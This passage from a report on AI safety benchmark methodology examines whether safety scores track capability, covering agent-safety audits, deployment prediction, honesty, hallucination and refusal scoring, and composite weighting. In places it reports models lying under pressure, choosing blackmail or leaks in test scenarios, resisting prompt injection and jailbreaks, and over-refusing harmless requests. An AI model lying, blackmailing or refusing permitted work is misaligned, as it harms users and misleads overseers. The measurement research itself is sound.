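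These results also show why benchmarks with different content can still produce similar scores. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grouped the prompts of five safety datasets by meaning and found that one concentrated on privacy and another on self-harm. Those differences matter for coverage, but if models that refuse one kind of harmful request usually refuse the others, two refusal benchmarks with no topics in common may still rank models the same way.

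### Averaging scores that disagree

Averaging safety benchmarks can mislead when some of them are negatively correlated. For example, given the correlations above, an equally weighted average of standardised scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard would correlate at more than 0.8 with each of the first two, which test refusal, and at −0.32 with OR-Bench-Hard. A model with a higher average would therefore tend to be worse at answering harmless requests, because two of the three tests reward strictness.

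Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show that reversing OR-Bench-Hard makes the average far more consistent. When they used 25 well-chosen questions to estimate the models' ranking on the three-benchmark average, the estimate correlated with the full ranking at 0.79 before the reversal and 0.96 after it. But the reversed average gives points for refusing harmless requests, so it would be a good way to study how strict models are but a bad way to choose the best one.

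Another option is to average the two refusal benchmarks first, then give refusal and over-refusal equal weight. The refusal average correlates at about −0.74 with OR-Bench-Hard, so most of the differences in strictness cancel out. The final score correlates at 0.36 with each half and is higher for models that can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. But noise doesn't cancel in the same way, so if both halves had a reliability of 0.95, the final score's reliability would be only 0.81.

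The average correlation between pairs of all eight benchmarks was 0.10. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average score on eight such tests would correlate at only 0.47 with the average score on eight similar tests. For capability benchmarks that correlate at 0.675, the figure would be 0.94. A developer's place in a safety ranking can therefore depend heavily on which safety tests the ranking includes.

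An average of safety benchmarks can be meaningful even when the correlations between them are low. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns by adding up five signs that need not correlate. A safety index can likewise summarise several things that all matter. Builders of composites such as Artificial Analysis's Safety Index then have to judge how much each one matters when they set the weights. The summary can't support claims about any one part. Among models that Stewart and colleagues matched on overall HarmBench ability, OpenAI's and Anthropic's still differed on 13 individual requests. When the researchers matched models separately within each of the three types of request, only one difference remained.

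### None of the three studies controls for capability

Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons don't account for general ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included models with about 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters but didn't add a capability score. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of each language, but the "ability" in their formula is a model's tendency to respond safely.

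Controlling for capability could reduce the agreement between safety benchmarks, as in the earlier example of an honesty test and a robustness test, but it could also reveal agreement. Suppose truthfulness correlates with capability at 0.7 and refusal strictness at −0.3, roughly the pattern Ren and colleagues found for similar tests. The correlation of 0.01 between truthfulness and strictness would then become 0.32 with capability held constant. Among equally capable models, the stricter ones would tend to be more truthful, even though the two traits look unrelated across all models.

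Desai and colleagues suggest subtracting the first principal component of all their benchmarks. Most of those benchmarks are safety tests, so this could also remove some of the safety differences between models. A component built from only the capability benchmarks would be a better control. Other researchers could apply it without retesting any models, because the published scores cover both kinds of benchmark for the same 53 models. Some agreement between the safety benchmarks would probably remain, as it did between AgentHarm and a jailbreak test when Wang and colleagues held capability constant.

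## Checking safety scores against outside outcomes and altered models

Two safety tests can agree among equally capable models and still both poorly predict how safely those models behave in use. Researchers can check for this by seeing whether the scores predict an outcome outside the tests, such as how often users receive harmful replies, or whether the scores fall when someone deliberately makes a model less safe.

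The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions, which is a reason to check scores against real outcomes. Even a score that tracks harm may not change in proportion to it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* notes that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm.

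### The incremental-validity test

A safety score has incremental validity if adding it to a capability score explains more of the variance in an outcome, such as how often models cause harm in use.

Say capability correlates 0.7 with the outcome, the safety score correlates 0.6 with it, and the two scores correlate 0.7 with each other. Capability alone explains 0.7², or 49%, of the variance. Writing c for capability, s for the safety score and y for the outcome, the rise is

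$$\Delta R^2 = \frac{(r_{sy} - r_{cy}\,r_{cs})^2}{1 - r_{cs}^2} = \frac{(0.6 - 0.49)^2}{1 - 0.49} \approx 0.02$$

The safety score alone explains 36% of the variance in the outcome, but it adds only about 2 percentage points to what capability already explains. Its overlap with capability would by itself produce a correlation of 0.49 with the outcome, so only the excess over 0.49 suggests that the score predicts something capability doesn't.

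A rise of 0.02 in explained variance is hard to distinguish from chance. With 20 models, adding a column of random numbers would raise it by about 0.03 on average. A researcher would need roughly 170 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect this small.

Noise in the capability score could also produce the whole rise. We could see exactly these three correlations if the "safety" test were just a second capability test with a reliability of 0.60 and the capability score had a reliability of 0.82.

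A clear rise shows that the safety score contains information about the outcome that this capability score lacks. Training a model to score higher still might not reduce harm, because another factor, such as a developer's carefulness, could both raise the score and reduce harm.

### An audit of agent-safety benchmarks

Wang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on four benchmarks for AI agents. In R-Judge, models must spot unsafe records. AgentHarm gives an agent a higher safety score the less of each harmful task it completes. InjecAgent and AgentDojo both measure how often an agent resists instructions that an attacker has planted in the output of its tools. Only five models have results on AgentDojo, which is too few to analyse.

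The panel had 22 models from nine developers, all released in 2024 and 2025. Of these, 18 had usable scores on the other three benchmarks. The capability control was the average of standardised scores on 500 MMLU questions and the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. Both test knowledge and reasoning on fixed questions, so the control may miss the planning and tool-use skills that agents need.

The three outcomes were a model's success on 40 customer-service tasks from τ²-Bench, how often it avoided blackmail or leaking secrets in 100 decisions in fictional scenarios, and how safely it answered 50 forbidden requests, each presented with three jailbreak prompts.

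The first row of the table gives capability's raw rank correlation with each outcome. The other rows give partial correlations, with capability held constant.

| Score | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (raw) | 0.60 | −0.44 | 0.08 |
| R-Judge, harmless records passed | −0.09 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| R-Judge, balanced accuracy | 0.19 | 0.04 | −0.20 |
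| InjecAgent | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on harmless records and its accuracy on unsafe ones.

Only the 0.72 correlation between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance, mentioned earlier, is clearly different from zero. Both tests measure whether a model helps with harmful requests, so the correlation is evidence of convergent validity for that one property but provides little evidence about safety in general.

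The audit has some evidence against two less favorable explanations for the partial correlation of 0.72. First, AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so less capable agents could look safe. But when the researchers replaced the AgentHarm score with models' refusal rate, the partial correlation was still 0.67. Second, models could do well on both tests by refusing everything. But AgentHarm scores had almost no relation (0.01) to how often models answered harmless requests that look harmful.

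Missing results are a bigger worry, because two models had no usable AgentHarm score. If both had scored 0.90, the partial correlation would fall to 0.46, and the interval from resampling developers would run from −0.22 to 0.90.

### Why the audit's null results establish little

The designer of a safety test would hope for a near-zero correlation with task success, since a safety test shouldn't measure competence at customer service. A near-zero correlation with either of the other two outcomes would be disappointing. The audit can't establish that any of these correlations is near zero, because it could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more. To reach that threshold, a safety score would have to explain about 38% (0.62 squared) of the variance that capability leaves unexplained. In the worked example above, the safety score explains less than 5%.

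The intervals are correspondingly wide. AgentHarm's partial correlation with task success could be anywhere from −0.79 to 0.23. At the lower end, agents that complete less of the harmful tasks would also be much worse at ordinary tasks, which would matter to anyone choosing an agent.

Some of the estimates also change with the scoring rule or the choice of models. R-Judge's correlation of 0.37 with avoiding blackmail and leaks drops to 0.04 under balanced accuracy. Adding five newer models to the panel lowered the original 0.37 to 0.23. Wang and colleagues planned each stage after seeing earlier results and treat all the analyses as exploratory.

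Capability's correlations also changed when the panel grew. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks went from −0.44 to −0.16 with 40 models, and its correlation with resisting jailbreaks went from 0.08 to 0.34 with 41. Neither change is statistically clear, so we don't know whether more capable models are more or less prone to blackmail.

But models of similar capability behaved very differently. DeepSeek-V3 avoided blackmail and leaks in 19% of decisions, while o3-mini, which had about the same capability score, avoided them in 99%. A good safety benchmark therefore has plenty of variation to predict, although this audit was too small to show which benchmarks predict it.

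The audit's firmest finding, which requires no outcome data, is that a model that labels every R-Judge record "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 real models with valid results. R-Judge's headline score is F1, which combines the share of a model's "unsafe" verdicts that are correct with the share of unsafe records it catches. A model that always answers "unsafe" scores 2π/(1 + π), where π is the fraction of records that are unsafe. In R-Judge π is 0.527, so this model would score 0.69.

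### Real use as the outcome

The audit's three outcomes are themselves tests. Developers can use better outcomes, because they can see how their models behave with users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to check how well OpenAI's safety tests had predicted changes from one model to the next.

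The tests used real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. They covered nine kinds of disallowed content, such as hate and self-harm, across three model changes between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, which gave 27 cases. The tests correctly predicted whether the problem would become more or less common in real use in 16 of them. Random guessing would be right in 13 or 14 on average. The tests were right in 7 of the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

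A ceiling explains some of the misses. No model failed the extremism test, so the test predicted no change each time, but the real rate went from 0.1 to 2.0, 0.8 and then 4.6 per 100,000 replies. Other misses were plain errors. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the failure rate on the test for violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but the real rate fell by almost half.

A second method, called deployment simulation, did better. The researchers took recent real conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. The rate of bad replies in these simulations predicted the direction of change in 20 of the 27 cases and in 12 of the 13 with large changes. The same automated graders labelled both the simulated and real replies, so shared grading errors could explain some of the agreement.

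The study also compared the simulation with a simple prediction, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. This is also a test of incremental validity, with the previous model's record in place of capability. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but no better on average. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but nobody knows in advance which rates will change that much.

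Four models from one company are far too few to control for capability, and outsiders can't add more because the conversations are private. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests a public substitute called WildChat, a set of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share. The paper ranks five OpenAI models by how often each kind of misbehaviour occurred, once on WildChat and once in real use. The average rank correlation across 18 kinds was 0.57. Predictions were much worse for the kinds most connected with agentic work, such as lying about tools.

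Sheahan and Carroll also had a model check replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts for any misaligned behaviour. For 11 models from several developers, the resulting ranking correlated 0.97 with one from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that puts models through long invented scenarios. This is surprising because WildChat is mostly short everyday chats, while Petri targets behaviour such as deception and resisting oversight. The researchers suggest that both may be measuring a general "safety-quality factor", which would include common failings such as making things up.

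Neither ranking is adjusted for capability. To fully explain a 0.97 correlation between the rankings, a capability score would have to correlate about 0.985 with each, so the rankings probably share something else as well. That other factor could be ordinary good conduct in conversation, with little bearing on rare and serious failures.

### Why nobody seems to use real incidents

Actual harm would be the most convincing outcome, but no published study seems to regress real incidents on models' safety scores. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) describes some of the difficulties its authors met in working with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm. Linking incidents to a system by the name of the tool or vendor is unreliable, partly because a popular model accumulates incidents from many unrelated uses. The database's coverage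 also favours events that attracted media or academic attention.

Incident counts therefore need to be adjusted for usage. Suppose one model has 30 reported incidents and 300 million users, and another has 5 incidents and 10 million users. The first has six times as many incidents but a fifth of the rate per user. Developers rarely publish usage in enough detail to calculate this rate, and even a correct rate would depend on what people use each model for.

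The same problem has a longer history in self-driving cars. California records how often automated driving disengages, and researchers have criticised the use of these figures to compare companies. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) proposes conditions that operational and compliance data should meet before anyone uses them to compare AI systems.

### The known-groups test

Evaluators can also test a score on models whose relative safety is already known. A score that measures safety should differ between a model and a less safe copy of equal capability. If it measures only safety, it should also be about the same for a small model and a large one that are equally safe. A score that differs only in the second comparison is probably measuring capability.

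Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) ran both comparisons in *When No Benchmark Exists*. They wanted a way to check safety scores in settings without a labelled benchmark, such as Norwegian public services. In their tool, SimpleAudit, one model plays a user and probes the model under test, and another grades the conversation. They tested Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters, along with copies altered to remove refusals.

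They ran each model ten times on eight Norwegian scenarios. At each size, they calculated the chance that a random run of the ordinary model scored higher than a random run of its altered copy. With the larger auditors and graders, this chance was between 0.89 and 1.00. Ten runs of each model make 100 pairs, so 0.89 amounts to the altered copy scoring higher in about 11 of them.

SimpleAudit's score also rises with model size. Among the ordinary models, differences between the models under test accounted for 86% of the variance that remained after removing the effects of the auditor and grader. In a separate comparison, Qwen models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters averaged 23, 42 and 60 out of 100 on Norwegian scenarios. The score is clearly not independent of capability, though larger models may actually give safer advice about healthcare or public services.

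Gautam and colleagues check that a safety score separates the altered copies of a model, depends more on the model under test than on the auditor or grader, and is stable across runs. A pure capability test could pass the last two checks.

The stability figures also make the scores look more stable than they are. For ordinary models, a scenario's score from one run was typically 8.3 points from the ten-run average, while the average of nine runs was within 0.9 points. But those nine runs were among the ten, so the second gap had to be a ninth of the first. The ten-run average is probably about 3 points from the model's long-run score.

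### Which scores followed safety and which followed size

The same researchers then applied both comparisons to the 38 dimensions on which Petri grades a conversation. They compared the 9-billion-parameter model with its altered copy for safety, and compared the ordinary 4- and 35-billion-parameter models for size. In the table, a dimension counts as responding if its score changed by at least half a point on a ten-point scale and the difference was statistically significant.

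| Dimension responded to | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 4 | Cooperating with human misuse; putting the user above the developer's instructions |
| Size only | 4 | Realism of the scenario; unprompted bizarre behaviour |
| Both | 6 | "Concerning"; "disappointing"; "needs attention" |
| Neither | 3 | Over-refusal; being funny |
| Too rare to tell | 21 | – |

The dimensions that tracked only safety describe specific kinds of conduct. Scores on the broad verdicts changed most when refusals were removed, by more than 3.5 points, but they also changed with model size. A designer who wants a score distinct from capability should therefore probably ask the grader about specific acts.

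"Unprompted bizarre behaviour" shows why the altered copies are needed. At two of the three model sizes, its scores separated ordinary models from altered ones no better than chance. They had looked like a sound measurement because they differed consistently between models and hardly depended on the auditor or grader.

Each comparison in the table rests on one pair of models, so the sorting is provisional. The size comparison is also flawed because its two models differ in design as well as size. The 35-billion-parameter model uses only about 3.5 billion parameters at a time, while the 27-billion-parameter model uses all of its parameters. The larger model scored 12 points lower on an English set of safety scenarios.

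The known-groups test compares a model with a deliberately altered copy, so a drop in the safety score must come from the alteration. A correlation between released models can't establish the cause in this way. To attribute the drop to safety, researchers also have to confirm that the copy is as capable as the original, for example by running capability benchmarks on both.

Removing refusals is a drastic change, so a safety score that detects it may still misrank two ordinary models that both refuse most harmful requests. Detecting this change is also no evidence that the score measures other kinds of safety, such as honesty or privacy. Researchers would need models altered in those respects to test that.

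*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses a version of the test that is easier to run, keeping the model the same and changing only its instructions. On a multiple-choice test of misalignment, GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned answer less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to pick what a misaligned AI would choose. Capability can't explain the gap, since both results come from the same model.

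But this mainly shows that GPT-5.2 can tell which answers are bad. A misaligned model with the same ability could pass by picking the good ones. The paper's other check is more persuasive because the models weren't instructed to score badly. Models that had become broadly misaligned after training on narrow examples of harmful behaviour also scored much worse on the test.

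## Scoring rules that separate safety from capability

Testing deliberately altered models can show that a score responds to safety. Whether the score also rises with capability often depends on the formula used to score the models' answers, and two formulas applied to the same answers can lead to opposite conclusions.

### Calibration

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when they predict a 70% chance of rain. Likewise, a well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. A common way to score this is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues split it into two parts:

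$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{E\big[(a_c - c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{E\big[a_c(1-a_c)\big]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

Here c is the stated confidence, $a_c$ is the share of answers given with that confidence that are right, and E is the average over all answers. Four invented models show how the parts behave:

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score |
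|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | Always 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| B | 60% | Always 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| C | 90% | Always 52% | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| D | 60% | 95% on half the questions and 25% on the rest, and right that often | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Models A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but A has a much better Brier score because it answers more questions correctly. Model C is very poorly calibrated, yet it also has a better Brier score than B.

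Real models follow the same pattern. Among chat models answering MMLU questions, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.955. The root-mean-square calibration error, which is the square root of the Brier score's first part, correlated at only 0.201. The figures were 0.986 and 0.025 for base models, and 0.985 and 0.152 for image classifiers. Using other question sets made little difference. With 26 chat models, the 95% interval around 0.201 runs from about −0.20 to 0.55, so the calibration error may be correlated with accuracy, but much less strongly than the Brier score is.

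Ren and colleagues note that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model, because accuracy stays roughly fixed. They still recommend calibration error for those comparisons, as well as for comparisons between models.

Dropping refinement removes most of the influence of capability, but it also removes the credit for knowing which answers to trust. Models B and D have the same accuracy and a calibration error of zero, but D is far more useful because its users can rely on the confident half of its answers and check the rest. Calibration error does not reflect this difference, which refinement captures. Even a model that guesses among four options and always reports 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

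### Honesty

A model that says something false may be lying or mistaken, and most truthfulness tests can't distinguish the two. *The MASK Benchmark* distinguishes them by finding out what the model believes before judging what it says.

Each of the 1,500 examples in the MASK benchmark tests a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, such as a request to write a press statement for someone the truth would embarrass. Separately, the researchers ask the model about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. Another language model converts each reply into a value for the proposition. A program then scores the statement made under pressure as a lie if it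 contradicts the model's belief, and scores the belief as an error if it contradicts the known answer.

The procedure works reasonably well. The automated result matched Ren and colleagues' hand labels 86.4% of the time on a set of 150 examples. When they later asked GPT-4o, with the pressure removed, whether it had lied, its answers agreed with the benchmark in 83.6% of the clear cases.

As reported earlier, accuracy rises with training compute while honesty scores fall. But the honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so a model also gets credit when it evades the question or holds no belief. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, has the best honesty score because it lied in only 13.1% of examples, but it was openly honest in only 13.9%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% and was openly honest in 47.6%.

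The published results for 32 models allow a comparison of three ways of scoring the same replies:

| Honesty score | Rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Share of examples without a lie | −0.55 |
| Share of examples with an honest statement | 0.10 |
| Honest statements as a share of honest statements and lies | −0.49 |

Honesty looks unrelated to capability under the middle rule, partly because two effects happen to offset each other: weak models often lack a belief to be honest about, and stronger models lie more often. The last rule excludes evasions and missing beliefs, and under it honesty is still clearly negatively correlated with capability.

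Ren and colleagues ran a similar check by removing examples where a model had no belief. The negative correlation between honesty and compute weakened but remained. When they instead ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied at least once, removing the examples without a belief left no correlation. The finding that larger models are no more honest is therefore better supported than the finding that they are less honest.

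MASK defines honesty separately from accuracy, so a model that states a false belief it holds counts as honest. The two can still be correlated across models, but that correlation would be a finding about the models. A test that marked every false statement as dishonest would produce a correlation simply because of how it scores answers.

### Hallucination

A hallucination here means a confident wrong answer from a model that should have admitted it didn't know. Scoring by accuracy alone encourages guessing, because a guess might be right and admitting ignorance never earns points. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that incentive in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark built by Artificial Analysis. They asked models 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics and told them that admitting ignorance was better than answering wrongly.

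A grading model sorts the replies into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a). These counts give three scores:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

$$\text{index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The index combines accuracy (A) and the hallucination rate (H) as 100 × (A − H(1 − A)). GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so its index was about −10. Grok 4 had the same accuracy but a hallucination rate of 64%, so its index was about 0. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8, despite a slightly lower accuracy of 36%.

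The hallucination rate covers only questions the model did not answer correctly, so a model with any accuracy below 100% could in principle have any rate from 0% to 100%. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but did not consistently hallucinate less. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

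Two equally knowledgeable models can hallucinate at very different rates. On a second benchmark, *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.80% of the subjects correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30.00% of them and Gemma on 58.67%, because Llama declined to answer far more often.

The hallucination rate still depends partly on knowledge. Suppose one model would get 20% of questions right if it answered them all, and another would get 80%, but each declines half at random. Out of 100 questions, the weaker model gives 10 right answers and 40 wrong ones. Its hallucination rate, which is wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus declined questions, is 40 / 90, or 44%. The stronger model gives 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so its rate is 10 / 60, or 17%. The stronger model appears better at declining questions it would get wrong, although both decline at random.

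The formula treats every declined question as one the model didn't know. A better formula would count a declined question as unknown only if the model couldn't answer it. *Do I Really Know?* (2026), a paper on training models to check their own facts, sets up the problem this way but has to assume an oracle that reveals what the model knows. An evaluator could approximate this oracle by asking each question again with no option to decline, much as MASK measures a model's beliefs without pressure.

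"Hallucination rate" also has more than one meaning. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) defines it as wrong answers divided by all questions, which equals the share of questions the model attempts multiplied by its error rate on those. Suppose that, on a 100-question test, one model attempts 20 questions and gets 18 right, while another attempts all 100 and gets 95 right. Their rates are 2% and 5% by this definition, but 2.4% and 100% by the AA-Omniscience definition, because the second model answered all five of the questions it got wrong instead of abstaining. Neither definition shows that the second model gave over five times as many right answers, so the paper requires accuracy to be read together with the share of questions attempted.

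Some models do abstain too often. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a test on Arctic science where some questions lack a correct option, ChatGPT Astra had the highest accuracy of eight models but also declined 63.0% of the questions that did have a correct option.

A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%, the best possible. Something close to this happened on an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, where MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%, but was far behind the leaders on accuracy.

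The index only partly limits the advantage of declining. A model that declined everything would score 0, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models in the original study. Jackson and colleagues suggest deducting half a point for a wrong answer instead of a full point. If a wrong answer loses t points and a right one earns 1, answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above t / (1 + t). That threshold is 50% with a full-point penalty and 33% with a half-point penalty. The right penalty therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which is greater for a drug dose than for a pub quiz.

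### Refusal

A refusal benchmark made up only of harmful requests gives full marks to a model that refuses everything. Prompting a model to be cautious can also raise its score substantially, with no change to the model itself. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, the models' estimated safety on HarmBench rose by a median of 1.69 units on the item response theory (IRT) scale. For a typical question with a slope of 1, that would raise the chance of a "safe" response from 50% to 84%.

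The usual remedy is to add harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. A designer might pair "How do I kill my neighbour's dog?" with "How do I kill a frozen program?" The two share a verb and a sentence structure, so a model that reacts only to alarming words will treat them alike. A simple score is then the refusal rate on the harmful requests minus the refusal rate on their harmless partners:

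| Invented model | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Answers everything | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Refuses half at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Strict | 95% | 40% | 55 |
| Discerning | 90% | 5% | 85 |

Subtracting a model's refusal rate on harmless requests from its refusal rate on harmful ones gives a score of about zero to any model that refuses without distinguishing between them. Some designers might prefer to pair each harmful request with a harmless one and award a point only when the model handles both correctly. That rule also gives zero to a model that refuses everything or answers everything, but a model that refuses half of all requests at random would score about 25%.

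But telling such requests apart takes understanding, so pairing probably brings capability back into the score. A model that can't tell a chemistry lesson from a recipe for poison has to refuse both or answer both. Strictness is closer to a pure propensity, but more of it isn't always better. Users want discernment, which is partly a skill. Publishing both refusal rates is useful because it lets readers see whether strictness or discernment has changed.

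### Mixing correctness and confidence on purpose

Some evaluators have good reasons to keep capability in. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted what it calls the Decision Score for "decision models", which pick from a fixed set of options and attach a probability to each. For every question the score is

$$50 \times \big(1 + c - (p-c)^2\big)$$

where p is the model's probability for its chosen answer, and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer earns between 50 and 100 and a wrong one between 0 and 50, with the extremes going to confident answers. Averaged over a test, this equals 50 × (1 + accuracy − Brier score).

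The formula comes from how businesses use these models. They act on an answer if the model's confidence is above some threshold, and otherwise pass the question to a person or a stronger model. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and passing the question on is worth t. It then makes sense to act only when p is above t. Averaging the payoff over every t from 0 to 1 gives

$$cp + \frac{1-p^2}{2}$$

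which is exactly the Decision Score divided by 100. A business's own threshold may be far from the middle of that range, but the average avoids having to choose one for everybody.

A model gets its highest expected score by reporting its true chance of being right, so exaggerating its confidence lowers that score. In many cases, accuracy still counts for much more than calibration. Models A and B from the calibration table would score 90.5 and 68. If A reported 100% confidence every time, it would lose only half a point.

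On harder tests, calibration can matter as much as accuracy. In a document-reading test that requires 15 correct answers to pass each document, Clef passed 36% of documents and Celeris-1.1 Decision passed 24%. Their Brier scores were 0.27 and 0.15, so both received a Decision Score of 54.5. That tie may well be useful to someone choosing a model, but it doesn't show whether Celeris is better calibrated. A researcher asking that would need the separate accuracy and calibration results, which Artificial Analysis also publishes.

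### Designing capability out or adjusting for it later

Researchers can instead keep a mixed score and remove the effect of capability afterwards, as Kearns did using model size and Zhu did using release date. Ren and colleagues argue in *Safetywashing* that researchers should build the control into the benchmark, because other people ignore instructions about how to use a score. In their example, early researchers studying whether image classifiers cope with corrupted pictures proposed measures that controlled for capability, but later researchers drifted to measures that didn't, and those correlated more strongly with capability.

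Building the separation into the scoring rule also has practical advantages. The calibration error and the MASK score can each be calculated for a single model, whereas an adjusted score depends on the other models in the panel and changes as models are added. Adjustment also has the problems described in earlier sections, including noise in the capability score and doubts about its scale. The choice of control can go out of date too. Zhu found that training compute added little once release date was accounted for, and suggests that the variable to adjust for has changed over time.

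Penalizing wrong answers is not enough to separate safety from capability. One of the twelve benchmarks in Zhu's data had such a penalty, and its scores still correlated positively with those of all the others.

The main danger of a separated score is that a useless model can rank first. An expert and a guesser who admits to guessing can have the same calibration error, and very small models had the best results on both MASK and the earlier AA-Omniscience hallucination rate. Consistency scores have the same problem. AA-Symmetry, another test from Artificial Analysis, checks whether a model gives the same answer when someone rewords the question or reorders the options. The firm reports that Baseten's models lead because they so often and so consistently say they don't know.

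These results don't make the scores invalid. A model that never makes anything up has a low hallucination rate, and a researcher studying how to reduce hallucination needs a number that doesn't rise whenever a model learns more facts. Ranking models by that number alone is a mistake, but publishing it beside accuracy solves most of the problem, as does comparing only models with similar accuracy, like the pair in *KGHaluBench*. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page now lists accuracy and the hallucination rate as separate parts of the firm's main index, so readers can see the trade-off between them.

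A score designed to separate safety from capability still needs the correlation checks. The MASK score was designed to exclude accuracy and correlates with it at −0.55, and the hallucination rate can fall because a model knows more. Adjusting the score for capability helps test the design. If the score changes little after adjustment on a suitable panel, the formula probably separates the two. If it changes a lot, the designer has to work out whether capability still affects the formula directly, as in the example of models that decline at random, or whether more capable models behave differently.

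## How composite leaderboards choose their weights

Readers who see accuracy beside the hallucination rate can decide for themselves how much each one matters. Most leaderboards instead combine several benchmarks into a composite index, a single score that ranks every model, using weights that set how much each benchmark counts. These weights can leave a reliability test that is distinct from general capability with almost no influence on the ranking. They can also turn a set of safety tests that are fairly distinct from general capability into a score that follows it.

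There is no single correct set of weights. Saisana and Tarantola (2002) adopted a definition of composite indicators in which the parts have no common unit of measurement and "no obvious way of weighting". Economists have worked on this problem for decades, mostly to rank countries by qualities such as competitiveness and technology. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) collects their methods.

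### Where the weights come from

Equal weights are the simplest choice. The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index, described in its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, averages models' scores on six tests of dangerous behaviour. But an index's designers still have to decide whether to weight tests or groups of tests equally. *Weights*, a chapter on building an index from 27 indicators, points out that weighting indicators equally gives unequal weights to the groups they belong to. In a suite with six mathematics tests and two honesty tests, honesty gets 25% of the weight if every test counts equally and 50% if both subjects do.

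Designers can also ask experts to set the weights. In the OECD's budget method, each expert distributes a fixed number of points among the indicators. The OECD recommends at most 10 to 12 indicators, because longer lists strain the experts too much. Experts can also do the scoring. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, and the final grades are averages of their assessments, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis's similarly named Safety Index tests models and doesn't grade companies.

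Statistical methods derive the weights from the benchmark scores. The first principal component gives more weight to benchmarks that correlate with the others, so it would give none to an honesty test that was uncorrelated with the rest of a capability suite. That suits a capability score but would be odd for a safety index. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that its index also derives its weighting from the data, giving more credit for good scores on difficult benchmarks.

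Finally, users can set the weights. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* page has a tool that recommends models based on how much the user values intelligence, speed and cost. This suits buyers, since a hospital and a games studio have different needs, but it doesn't produce a single ranking that everyone can cite.

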